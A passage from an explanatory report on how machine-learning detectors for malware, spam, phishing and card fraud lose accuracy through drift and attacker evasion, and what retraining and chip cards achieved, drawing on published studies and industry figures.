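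DREBIN's decline is weak evidence that attackers were trying to evade it. It was a research prototype, and malware writers in 2015 had much more reason to study the antivirus products on their victims' phones. Changes made to evade those products could still have hurt DREBIN, because it learned from similar signs. Its time-ordered scores therefore suggest how a detector loses accuracy when attackers aren't targeting it. A time-ordered test is still static in that it doesn't show how DREBIN would have done if millions of phones had relied on it and attackers had targeted it.

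A detector's performance can also decline because of how the dataset was assembled. The Windows detector in the extended TESSERACT study did noticeably worse from January 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 part.

Comparisons that hold one cause fixed come closer to separating drift from evasion. Harmless apps can serve as a control group because their developers have no reason to hide from malware detectors. Kamol and colleagues measured how far the features of each group had moved from their 2013 values and found that harmless apps had generally changed more than malware. A large shift in features can therefore come from ordinary changes in Android and programming habits, and is not by itself evidence of evasion. The result also fits poorly with Haque and colleagues' suggestion that false positives had stayed low because harmless apps behave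 more consistently over time. A better explanation may be that harmless apps changed a great deal without coming to resemble malware.

EMBER2024 holds the date roughly fixed and varies how hard the malware is to detect. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first but at least five unrelated products flagged in a rescan a month or more later. These files come from the same 64 weeks as the rest of the collection, and most of those weeks fall in the training period, so age can't be the main reason a detector misses them.

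The researchers mixed these files with 303,000 harmless ones and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.02 on this mixture. Their classifier scored 0.57 on these files, which had already evaded the antivirus industry, and 0.90 on 2,709 files from families absent from its training data, mixed with the same harmless files. Malware was rarer in the second mixture, which makes a high score harder to get, so the real difference is larger than the gap between the two scores.

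That still doesn't isolate evasion, because some of the 6,315 files may have escaped detection by being unusual rather than disguised. Many antivirus products also use machine learning, so a file that all of them missed was likely to be hard for another learned classifier to detect. Malware that permanently fools every product will be labelled harmless, so none of these datasets can include it as malware.

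Independent laboratories have run a version of the time-ordered test on commercial products. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, stopped products from updating and tested them on malware that appeared afterwards. In 2018 the British laboratory SE Labs did the same with Cylance's antivirus product, which relied on machine learning. Cylance paid for the test. A 2015 version of the product blocked well-known malware that appeared, on average, about two years later.

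In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced that a single method had got about 90% of 384 malicious files past the same Cylance product. The two results are compatible because SE Labs used malware that criminals had made for their own purposes, with no known interest in Cylance, whereas Skylight Cyber had studied the product and looked for a weakness. The product's performance against two years of new malware was little evidence that it could withstand an attacker who studied it.

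In evasion competitions, the malware and the detectors stay fixed, so any loss of accuracy comes from the attackers' changes and not from the passage of time. In a 2019 contest with 50 malicious Windows files and three detectors, the winner got every file past all three. The detectors were published research models without the other layers of a commercial product, so the result is stronger evidence about learned classifiers than about antivirus software as a whole.

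A 2025 contest for Android malware detectors scored drift and evasion on separate tracks. Entrants all met a 1% limit on false positives but differed widely in how well they withstood attack. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winner, which beat the next best entrant by a relative margin of up to 266% when the organisers' attacks altered the features directly and up to 217% when they altered the apps themselves.

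McFadden and colleagues built an automated attacker that received only a detector's label for each app, malicious or harmless. It got an average of 78.8% of malware samples past seven Android detectors. Years of drift had a comparable effect on the detectors in LAMDA. The datasets and detectors differ, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't show how much of the decline is due to evasion.

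### What updating recovers, and what it costs

Whatever causes the loss of accuracy, a developer can respond by retraining the detector on newer malware. The main expense is labelling the files. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 a day by hand.

The table compares three strategies over 48 months. In full retraining, the developer labels every new app each month and trains on all of them. In active learning, the developer labels only some of the apps, usually those the detector is least certain about. In rejection, the detector stays unchanged but can decline to judge uncertain cases, which are quarantined for someone to inspect. The third column converts the number of files into days, at 80 files a day. DeepDrebin is the neural network that uses DREBIN's features.

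| Strategy | Files to label or inspect | Days of work | AUT, DREBIN | AUT, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Active learning, 1% a month | 1,993 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Active learning, 5% a month | 10,052 | 126 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Active learning, 25% a month | 50,355 | 629 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Full retraining | 201,490 | 2,519 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Rejection | 29,391 (DREBIN), 35,127 (DeepDrebin) | 367, 439 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

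The first few labels each recover far more accuracy than later ones. Labelling 1% of new apps recovers nearly half the accuracy that full retraining does, and takes 25 days of work over four years. Full retraining would take 2,519 days of work, more than the 1,461 days in four years, so the average company could not keep up.

Rejection seems less worthwhile than labelling 5% of the apps, since it creates more work and improves performance less. In the original two-year study, it even lowered MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.28. But a company that inspects quarantined files also gets labels it could use for retraining, and the comparison doesn't include that benefit.

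Increasing the share of malware in the training data can raise a detector's AUT without new labels. Going from 10% to 50% malware raised MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.53. The detector missed 2,689 malicious apps instead of 5,689 but flagged 4,160 harmless apps instead of 274, so whether the change is an improvement depends on who has to deal with the false alarms.

The figures for retraining probably overstate its benefit somewhat. The researchers' labels came from antivirus verdicts, which Pendlebury and colleagues note take about a year to settle. A company that retrained every month would have to use verdicts that had not yet settled, which would be less reliable, especially for the newest and most evasive malware. Labelling by hand avoids the wait but brings back the limit of 80 files a day.

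Labelling a fixed number of new samples each month also does not stop the decline over longer periods. Kamol and colleagues tested an active-learning method that used the apps' contents and 400 labels a month. It scored 96% F1 on apps from 2014, 87% on those from 2016 and 2017, and 71% on those from 2018 to 2025. The last score is about twice what detectors without updates achieved in that period, but still a large drop. Another method with the same number of labels fell to 21%, so the choice of method can matter as much as the number of labels. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes a way to make retraining itself less work by using a small selection of typical and unusual older samples instead of the whole archive.

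Updating a malware detector also gives attackers new openings. Many updating schemes use a second model, a drift detector, to pick out unfamiliar files for rejection or labelling. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) attacked both these drift detectors and the classifiers they support. Some attacks that beat the classifier worked less well on the drift detector, so the second model can add some protection, but its developer has to test it under attack too.

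Updating a detector to correct for drift can also weaken its protection against evasion. McFadden and colleagues hardened a detector by training it on the output of their own attacking program, which cut the attacks' success rate to below 17% of malware samples. The training helped less when the attacker could make kinds of changes it had not included. Ordinary active learning then restored hardened detectors' accuracy on new malware but reduced their resistance to attack, a decline that a developer who checked only the detection rate would have missed. A modified form of active learning preserved both accuracy and resistance.

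## Spam and phishing filters under continual evasion

Archives of spam go back to 1998, and old versions of SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, remain available. Researchers can run old filters on new spam and new filters on old spam to see how spammers and filter developers reacted to one another. Android malware archives are less useful for this because the detectors in the Android studies were mostly prototypes that malware writers had no reason to evade.

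### How a statistical filter scores a message

A statistical filter learns from labelled mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. Naive Bayes, the most popular kind in the mid-2000s, gives each message the score

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)],

where the sum runs over the words in the message. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. A word four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds log 4 to the score, and a word four times as common in legitimate mail subtracts log 4, so the two cancel out. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others, and so takes no account of whether the words make sense together.

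### Padding spam with harmless words

Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested how padding a spam message with extra words affects two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They trained both filters on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They then padded one short spam message that both filters recognised, making 1,000 versions for each amount of padding, from 10 words to 400. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", passed 943 of the 1,000 versions padded with 100 common English words as legitimate. It passed none of the versions padded with 100 random dictionary words, but 858 of those padded with 400.

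Adding the original message to SpamBayes's training data cut the number of versions that passed from 943 to 735. With 200 or more common words added, every version still passed. Wittel and Wu did not retrain the filter on padded messages, which a developer would normally do once users reported them.

Wittel and Wu's result also depended on the message they chose. Meyer (2004) reran the test and reported the results in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list. With 50 common words added, SpamBayes let through 319 versions of the message, whereas Wittel and Wu had found none that passed with that many words. The original message scored only 0.93 for spam in Meyer's run, compared with 1.0 in theirs, so it was easier to get past the filter.

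Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), ran a much larger test alongside their theoretical work on counting queries. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by volunteers and tested them on 10,000 from the following week. One filter used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, which sets all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. At a false positive rate of 10% for both, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam, so an ordinary test would have favoured it.

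The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter. The attacker either guesses which words will help or first sends test messages to find out.

| Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

The maximum entropy filter did better than naive Bayes against an attacker who guessed which words to add, but much worse against one who could test words on the filter. It gave some words very large weights, so an attacker who found those words needed only a few of them. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

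Adding random dictionary words to messages made them look more like spam to both filters, apparently because so many spammers were already doing it. But the same tactic had helped against SpamBayes in Wittel and Wu's test, so whether even a simple attack succeeds depends on the mail the filter has learned from.

Whether evading a filter is worth the effort depends partly on how many people use it. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable for a spammer to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million messages delivered, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A filter could therefore do well for years at a small organisation and start to fail when a large provider adopts it.

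In Lowd and Meek's experiment, the attacks based on test messages cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% or 87%, depending on the attack, and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by more than 99%. They then retrained the filters with 5,000 more messages, in which they had padded the spam, and gave those messages extra weight. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack. But the attacker kept using the same list of 1,000 words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that developers could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

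Attackers can also target a filter's retraining. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Blaine Nelson and co-authors, found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable by causing it to block legitimate mail. Justin Mason (2008), who created SpamAssassin, replied on a mailing list that the idea resembled one published in 2004 and that he hadn't seen spammers use it. Even if an attack works in a laboratory, it may not interest spammers, who gain nothing when a filter blocks other people's mail.

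Lowd and Meek considered detecting padding by looking for lists of unrelated words, but expected attackers to turn the lists into plausible text, perhaps with a language model. Today's language models do this easily. Lowd and Meek's experiments predate these models by well over a decade, so the success rates they reported are a poor guide to how well current filters handle fluent generated text.

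### Which techniques died out

Pu and Webb (2006), in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, tracked spammers' techniques across three years of archived messages using SpamAssassin's rules, each of which detects one sign of how a message was built, such as an invalid date. Of 495 rules, 236 (48%) detected techniques that had completely or nearly died out by the end of that period, and 64 (13%) detected techniques that persisted. The rest showed mixed or erratic trends.

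Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), repeated the study with 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51% of techniques as extinct and 31% as persisting. The difference from Pu and Webb's 13% persisting may mean little, because Irwin and Friedman used a different version of SpamAssassin and their own definitions, as Pu and Webb had not published theirs. Both studies classed about half of the techniques as extinct. However, a technique can seem extinct when spammers have only changed it enough that the rule no longer matches. Irwin and Friedman suspect that every technique eventually disappears in its original form for this reason.

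In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues varied the age of both the filter and the spam by running six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They switched off the rules that depend on outside information, such as blacklists, because they could not recover what those lists had contained in earlier years.

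Each version's new rules matched less spam after its release, except for those in the newest version, which was less than a year old. The version from January 2007 was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Calais Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects their tactics and start to drop those tactics. That is plausible, but developers had written the rules to fit spam they had already seen, so the rules would have lost some matches even if spammers had ignored the filter.

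Changes in individual techniques are better evidence, though their timing doesn't always match changes in the filters. Pu and Webb argued that filters had driven out a way of disguising text with HTML. Calais Guerra and colleagues consider this confirmed because SpamAssassin introduced rules against it. But those rules came out in June 2004, and use of the technique had been falling since the end of 2003. Other filters may have detected it earlier, or spammers may have had another reason to drop it.

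Detection alone did not stop spammers from using a technique. Illegal characters appeared in the subject lines of 1% of spam before SpamAssassin tested for them and 5% afterwards. SpamAssassin adds up the scores of all the rules a message matches and usually blocks the message at five points, so spammers can keep using a detected technique if their messages score below five in total.

How hard a technique is to replace also seems to affect whether it persists. Many of the techniques that nearly vanished were formatting mistakes or giveaway wording that a spammer could fix by updating some software. Subject lines entirely in capitals, for example, fell from 13% of spam to 1%. Five of the ten persistent techniques that Calais Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the mail server. Spammers were increasingly using botnets, networks of hijacked computers,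 and changing how those computers appeared was probably harder than rewriting a subject line. In *Today is my six year mark* (2010), a Microsoft spam fighter named the growth of botnets as the biggest change since 2004, followed by the sending of spam through trusted services such as Gmail and Yahoo. A filter test that varied only the wording of messages would have missed both changes.

Many spammers hardly adapted. About 41% of the messages in the archive were of a kind that every version of SpamAssassin, including the one from 2002, detected more often than not. Another 36% were of a kind that got past most of the older versions, but the versions from 2007 and 2009 caught almost all of them. Messages of the second kind still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, three years after SpamAssassin began catching them. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders relied on old bulk-mail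 software or believed that their methods still worked. Sullivan (2004), whose study they summarise, had called the volatility of spam a myth. In a sample of 2,500 messages, Sullivan attributed 70% of the variation in rule matches to a factor that stayed constant over time and 16% to one that changed.

Removing old rules from a spam filter is also risky, because old spam can return. The 2009 version of SpamAssassin dropped 253 of the 636 rules in the 2007 version. In 2010, the share of spam that the 2007 version matched best began to rise again, and Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed that the rules were gone. They recommend combining old and new filters.

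### The rise and fall of image spam

Image spam puts the sales message in a picture, which leaves little text for a word-scoring filter to analyze. According to iTnews' *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006* (2007), the security company IronPort found that image spam rose from 5% of all spam in October 2005 to 33% in January 2007. IBM put the share at more than 40% that winter, and found that image spam had almost stopped by the summer of 2007. A third of a test set collected in January would have been image spam, a technique that nearly disappeared within months.

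SpamAssassin's developers had released a tool to read the words in pictures by August 2006, according to Edge (2006) in *Fighting image spam*. Spammers had apparently been testing their pictures on SpamAssassin before sending them. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* describes another defence, which relies on spammers often sending batches of pictures that looked alike even though each file was different.

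These defences left spammers fewer options, because people still had to be able to read the pictures. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) describes fonts that text-reading software struggled with. Spammers seem to have abandoned these fonts because recipients also found them hard to read. They then turned to animated pictures, and image spam overall kept growing for several more months.

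Nobody established why image spam collapsed. The security company Marshal saw it fall from a peak of 40% of all spam in early 2007 to 15.6% in one week of May. In techpartner.news' *The end of image spam* (2007), Marshal's director of product management called better filters a possible reason and noted that the total amount of spam had not fallen. *Symantec Releases May Spam Report* (2007) records a smaller drop, from 37% to 27%, and warns that the figure had always fluctuated wildly. It adds that spammers were starting to use image upload services, so some of the images may have moved from attachments to websites.

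Image spam returned briefly, reaching 13.5% of spam in October 2008 and 13% in April 2009 by IBM's count. A developer who removed image checks after the collapse would have needed them again a little over a year later.

### Detection speed on large services

Facebook's automated defence system was making 25 billion checks a day by March 2011. Stein and colleagues helped build it around the cycle of attack, detection, defence and mutation. In one case, phishers sent repetitive messages from hijacked accounts. Filters caught the pattern easily, so the phishers disguised the text. When Facebook began checking the IP addresses the messages came from, the phishers had to use botnets and proxy networks, which cost more. Facebook eventually stopped this attack, though similar ones continued.

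Stein and colleagues preferred features that are hard for an attacker to change, even when other features might make the classifier more accurate on past data. Language models have since made wording even easier to vary, so filters that rely mainly on text ought to lose accuracy faster than those that also use addresses or account history.

They also delayed attackers' feedback by hiding the system's response. For example, the owner of a suspected phishing account might still see the messages it had sent, even though the intended victims did not.

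Responding quickly to an attack could matter more than accuracy. Stein and colleagues charted one phishing attack hour by hour. The attacker began with a few accounts and used them to capture more, so the number of messages grew exponentially within a couple of hours. The system detected the attack in the eighth hour. Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

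The published description of Facebook's earlier system includes no overall detection rate, so it is better evidence of how Facebook approached the problem than of how well the system worked. In 2021, Xu, Li and colleagues described a newer Facebook system for finding abusive accounts that had evaded other detection methods.

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang et al., 2020) measured the harm caused by slow detection of phishing pages. These pages often load images and other files from the website they imitate, so the imitated company can see in its own records when someone opens one. The study used a large financial company's records from October 2018 to September 2019, which covered 404,628 phishing URLs.

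On average, the first visit to a phishing page came 9 hours and 42 minutes before anyone reported the page to a phishing feed, and was probably the attacker testing it. The first victim arrived about an hour later. About 63% of the victims had visited by the time of the report. The last victim arrived about 12 hours after the report, so the average attack lasted 21 hours. A blocklist that eventually included every one of these pages would have a detection rate of 100%, even though most of the victims would have arrived before the page was listed.

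Browser warnings took several hours after detection to have their full effect. After one hour, an attack was still 72% as effective as it had been just before detection. This fell to 44% after two hours and below 10% after seven.

The actual delays may be longer, because the researchers could time only pages that someone eventually reported. Their method also covered only about 39% of the known phishing sites imitating the company, and the others may have behaved differently.

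Most of the harm also comes from a small share of attacks, with the largest 10% accounting for 89% of victims. One campaign lasted 259 days, and the company recorded more than 145,000 visits to it by identifiable customers. A test that counts every phishing page equally would mostly measure how well a detector handles attacks that catch few people.

Detecting a phishing page late is still useful. At least 7.4% of the identifiable customers who visited one later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days after the visit. The company could often secure an account in that time, although the fastest criminals needed less than an hour.

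### What a high blocking rate counts

Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Attackers have been trying to evade email filters for decades, so this figure is good evidence that they do not always win in the end. But engineers constantly update the service, using user reports and information about senders. The figure is therefore little evidence that a filter would keep its test score if its developers stopped updating it.

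The blocking rate, like any overall detection rate, also depends on the mix of attacks, and much of that is crude spam that filters have long recognised. A service that blocks all of 990,000 crude messages and half of 10,000 carefully made ones has a blocking rate of 99.5%. If the amount of crude spam doubles, the rate rises to about 99.75%, though the service is no better at stopping skilled attackers. Counting messages also gives a harmless advertisement the same weight as a phishing email that lets a thief empty a bank account.

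Users may notice the number of spam messages that get through more than the percentage blocked. The Pew Research Center (2007) surveyed 1,405 American email users in February and March 2007, when image spam was near its peak. Of these, 37% had noticed more spam in their personal accounts, up from 28% in an earlier survey, and 55% said spam had made them trust email less, though people kept using it.

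A blocking rate leaves out legitimate messages that the filter wrongly stops, and a service can count missed spam only if someone reports it or a later check finds it. Facebook dealt with part of this problem by not applying a rule's response to a small group of users. For example, if the classifier labelled a friend request as unwanted, people in that group still received it, and engineers could check whether they rejected it. This compares what the classifier flags with what users do, but it can't find attacks that the classifier never flags.

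## Payment fraud and attackers who move elsewhere

Banks find it harder than email providers to learn what their detectors miss. People recognise most spam when they see it, but a cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment until the statement arrives, if at all. But trade bodies and central banks have counted fraud losses by type for decades, so researchers can look for signs that criminals have moved from one kind of fraud to another. In *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand (2002) warned that fraudsters adapt and, given time, usually find ways round preventive measures. Bolton and Hand considered detection essential when prevention fails.

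### How a card-fraud detector works

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on one that their industrial partner used every day. The system first checks the PIN, balance and card status, then uses a few simple rules to refuse the most obvious frauds. It authorises the remaining payments and scores each one against the cardholder's history, such as the usual amount and the location of the last purchase. Both handwritten rules and a classifier trained on past payments contribute scores. Investigators then phone the cardholders whose payments look most suspicious.

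The researchers had records of 76.6 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. The larger of their two datasets had about 185,000 payments a day, and they assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

Investigators' findings arrive quickly but cover only cards that the system has flagged. Cardholders' disputes can take weeks to arrive. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the company labels it genuine, even if it was an unnoticed fraud. Payments that the rules refused get no label, because the records used for training contain only authorised payments.

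### What late and missing labels do to a test

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments, and the existing rules refuse 600 of them. Investigators and cardholders identify 300 of the other 400, and the remaining 100 are recorded as genuine. The company then tests a new detector on those records, and it flags 240 of the 300 known frauds and 20 of the 100 unnoticed ones. The measured detection rate is 80%, but the detector actually caught 260 of the 400 frauds that the rules let through, or 65%. The test also counts those 20 unnoticed frauds as false positives. It doesn't show how the detector would handle the 600 refused payments, which matters if the company wants to replace the rules too. A bank could get some of the missing labels by exempting a few customers from its rules, as Facebook did with its filters, but it would have to pay for the frauds it let through.

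Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared detectors by how many fraudulent cards each detector put among the 100 that investigators checked each day. They also calculated the usual research measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a detector scores a random fraud higher than a random genuine payment. The table shows averages for August 2014 to May 2015, with late labels arriving after seven days.

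| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' findings only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Late labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both, in one classifier | 25 | 0.91 |
| Both, in two classifiers with averaged scores | 37 | 0.94 |
| Correct labels for every payment in the past week | 30 | 0.96 |

The last detector needs every payment to be labeled within a day, which no company can do, though most published tests assume it is possible. This detector has the best AUC but finds fewer fraudulent cards than the detector trained only on investigators' findings, which has the worst AUC. AUC measures how well a detector ranks all of a day's payments, but investigators see only the highest-ranked ones.

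Investigators' findings come from cards that the detector already considered suspicious, so they are a biased sample. The standard correction gives less weight to the kinds of payment that are overrepresented in the sample. Here those were the payments most likely to be fraudulent, and the corrected detector found 26 fraudulent cards per 100 instead of 32.

After release, the company's quickest measure is the share of checked cards that turn out to be fraudulent, but this can improve while fraud is getting worse. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tracked three detectors over time, and all three scored highest in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards. When fraud increases, more of the top 100 cards will be fraudulent even if the detector misses the same share as before. The company learns how much it missed only when disputes come in.

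To measure drift, the researchers left one detector unchanged and retrained another every day on labels that were 15 days late. In the 2014–15 data, the unchanged detector found an average of 23 fraudulent cards per 100 and the retrained one found 24. In the 2013 data, the figures were 20 and 24. Adding a second classifier for investigators' recent findings raised the figure to 38 in both periods. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drift came from fraudsters, because honest customers change their habits too, for example during holidays.

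### Simulated fraudsters

None of these tests included an attacker who was trying to get past the detector. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) write in *FRAUD-RLA* that researchers have largely overlooked such attacks on card-fraud detectors. Researchers began studying these attacks in bank fraud somewhat earlier. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) built a tool that disguises frauds to avoid detection, and confirmed on data from one of Italy's largest banks that such attacks are feasible.

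Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, varied how much a simulated fraudster knew about the detector. Attackers without full knowledge practised on a copy of it. On two real bank datasets, between 60% and 100% of the disguised frauds went undetected, depending on the detector. Knowing more did not significantly raise the success rate unless the attacker knew everything. Keeping only some details of a detector secret may therefore give a bank little protection.

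These success rates don't translate directly into losses. A simulation on stored records leaves out the cardholder, who may dispute the payment and get the card blocked. A fraudster imitating a customer who usually spends £50 also can't take £5,000 at once, so a detector may reduce losses even when most frauds get past it.

### Chip cards in Britain

The introduction of chip cards is a well-documented case for studying whether fraud is displaced from well-defended kinds of payment to weaker ones. Older cards carried fixed data on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy to make counterfeit cards. A chip generates a new code for each payment, so copied data is practically useless if the terminal reads the chip. British banks and payment companies spent more than £1 billion on chip cards, new terminals and customer education, according to American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade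 UK Chip Card Protections*.

The chip gives no protection against card-not-present fraud, in which someone uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post. The table's trade-body figures for 2004 come from The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005), those for 2008 from Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* and The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009), those for 2011 from Finextra's *UK card fraud losses fall to 11 year low*, and those for the last two years from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Amounts are in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation.

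| Year | Counterfeit cards | Card not present | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 129.7 | 150.8 | 504 |
| 2008 | 169.8 | 328.4 | 609.9 |
| 2011 | 36.1 | 220.9 | 341 |
| 2016 | 36.9 | 432.3 | 618.1 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 423.5 | 594.9 |

Chip and PIN became mandatory in Britain in 2005, but counterfeit fraud dipped only briefly before rising to its 2008 peak. Losses within the country had fallen sharply, as American Banker reported, but fraud abroad nearly doubled in the two years to 2008. Criminals were using stolen British card details in countries whose terminals still read the magnetic stripe. Counterfeit losses fell after more of those countries adopted chips, and by 2025 they were 96% lower than in 2004.

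A laboratory test could have shown correctly that criminals would be unable to copy the chip. To predict total losses, the banks also needed to know what the criminals would do next. If a defence stops losses of S, and criminals recover a share d of that by other means, the net saving is S × (1 − d). Testing the chip helps to estimate S but not d. Suppose the chip stops 90% of £130 million in counterfeit fraud, or £117 million. If criminals recover two thirds of that through card-not-present fraud, total losses fall by only £39 million. If they steal more through the new method than the chip stopped, d is greater than 1 and total losses rise.

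The British figures don't establish d either, because online shopping was also growing. Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, reported that card-not-present losses rose by 243% from 2001 to 2008 while online shopping rose by 524%. Losses per pound spent online therefore fell by roughly 45%, though the losses include phone and mail orders, which makes this figure imprecise. The growth of online shopping could explain the whole increase in losses even if no counterfeiter changed methods, but losses per pound might have fallen further without displacement.

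Total card fraud also fell relative to spending, from 0.14% in 2004 to 0.12% in 2008 and 0.057% in 2025. In pounds, total fraud was 18% higher in 2025 than in 2004, but prices rose much more. Chip cards may well have been worth the money, even though card-not-present losses nearly tripled.

Some of the fall in card-not-present losses after 2008 may reflect a shift of losses to customers. Light Blue Touchpaper, a security blog, points out that the figures at the time covered the losses of banks and merchants but not those of customers whose bank refused a refund. Banks were also introducing passwords for online purchases, under terms that made customers liable for payments confirmed with a password.

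### Chip cards in the United States

The United States switched to chip cards about a decade later. From October 2015, card networks made shops without chip terminals liable for counterfeit fraud on chip cards. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), a Federal Reserve report, compares 2015 with 2016, when chip payments rose from 3% to 26% of in-person card spending. Counterfeit fraud fell from $3.05 billion to $2.62 billion, and total in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion. Remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total card fraud increased.

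The growth of online shopping explains only part of that increase. Remote fraud rose from $15.45 to $18.71 per $10,000 of remote spending. If the rate had stayed at $15.45, remote fraud would have grown by about $0.37 billion instead of $1.17 billion. The other $0.80 billion is close to the $0.77 billion fall in in-person fraud, as one would expect if criminals had moved from in-person to remote fraud. But this is a single year's change, and Gerdes and colleagues warn against inferring much from it.

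Longer records for debit cards fit this explanation less well. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City calculated that counterfeit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard was $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015, $6.60 in 2017 and $9.10 in 2021. Terminals could still fall back on the magnetic stripe, and these networks didn't generally require a PIN. On networks that have traditionally used PINs, counterfeit fraud fell from $3.20 to $1.70 between 2015 and 2021.

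In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) found no surge in card-not-present fraud rates on debit cards right after the switch, although many other countries had seen one. On the Visa-type networks, the rate rose more between 2013 and 2015 than in the two years after. Some of the jump that Gerdes and colleagues recorded may therefore have been part of an existing trend. Hayashi suggests that American fraudsters had less reason to move because in-person fraud was still fairly easy. By 2015, American companies had also adopted better online defences than were available to countries that switched in the early 2000s.

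In-person fraud on American debit cards remains unusually common. In a 2026 update, the Kansas City Fed put it at $14.20 per $10,000 on the Visa-type networks in 2023, compared with $0.70 for credit and debit cards in the European Economic Area. Total debit-card fraud losses, in person and remote, rose from $7.80 to $17.60 per $10,000 of spending between 2011 and 2023, according to ICBA's *Fed report* (2025), a bankers' association's summary of Federal Reserve figures for larger card issuers. Chips made cards much harder to copy, but total losses still grew faster than spending.

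### When victims make the payment themselves

British banks now often ask online shoppers for a one-time passcode, and criminals respond by persuading customers to reveal it. UK Finance counted 3.2 million cases of card-not-present fraud in 2025, up from 1.4 million in 2016, but the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. The passcodes seem to have made each fraud less profitable without reducing the number of cases.

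Other criminals persuade victims to send the money themselves, which the industry calls authorised push payment fraud. These losses rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, while losses from payments that the account holder had not authorised fell by 5% to £703.4 million. UK Finance reports that banks stopped 70% of attempted unauthorised fraud by value in 2025, and its figures imply that they stopped about 67% in 2024. Total fraud losses still rose by 4%, because the whole increase came from authorised payments, which the blocking rate doesn't cover.

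There are signs of displacement among authorised scams too. Scams in which a criminal redirects a payment meant for a real company or person caused over half of authorised losses in 2020 and under a quarter in 2025. Banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the account, which can expose a redirected payment. The check doesn't help when the victim knows who they are paying and believes a false promise. Losses from such scams, which include fake investments and goods that never arrive, rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. But victims can take years to recognise an investment scam, so many of the cases recorded in 2025 probably began earlier.

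Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to refund most victims of scams in which the victim authorises the payment. The payments regulator, PSR (2026), reports that victims got back 88% of the money they lost to scams covered by the rules over the 18 months to March 2026. Refunds may encourage more victims to report scams, which would raise recorded losses even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

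The official British figures do not show how much fraud involves AI-generated voices or identities. UK Finance sorts authorised scams by type, payment method and channel, but not by whether the criminal used AI. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, the companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin warn that criminals use deepfakes when opening accounts, but they give no count.

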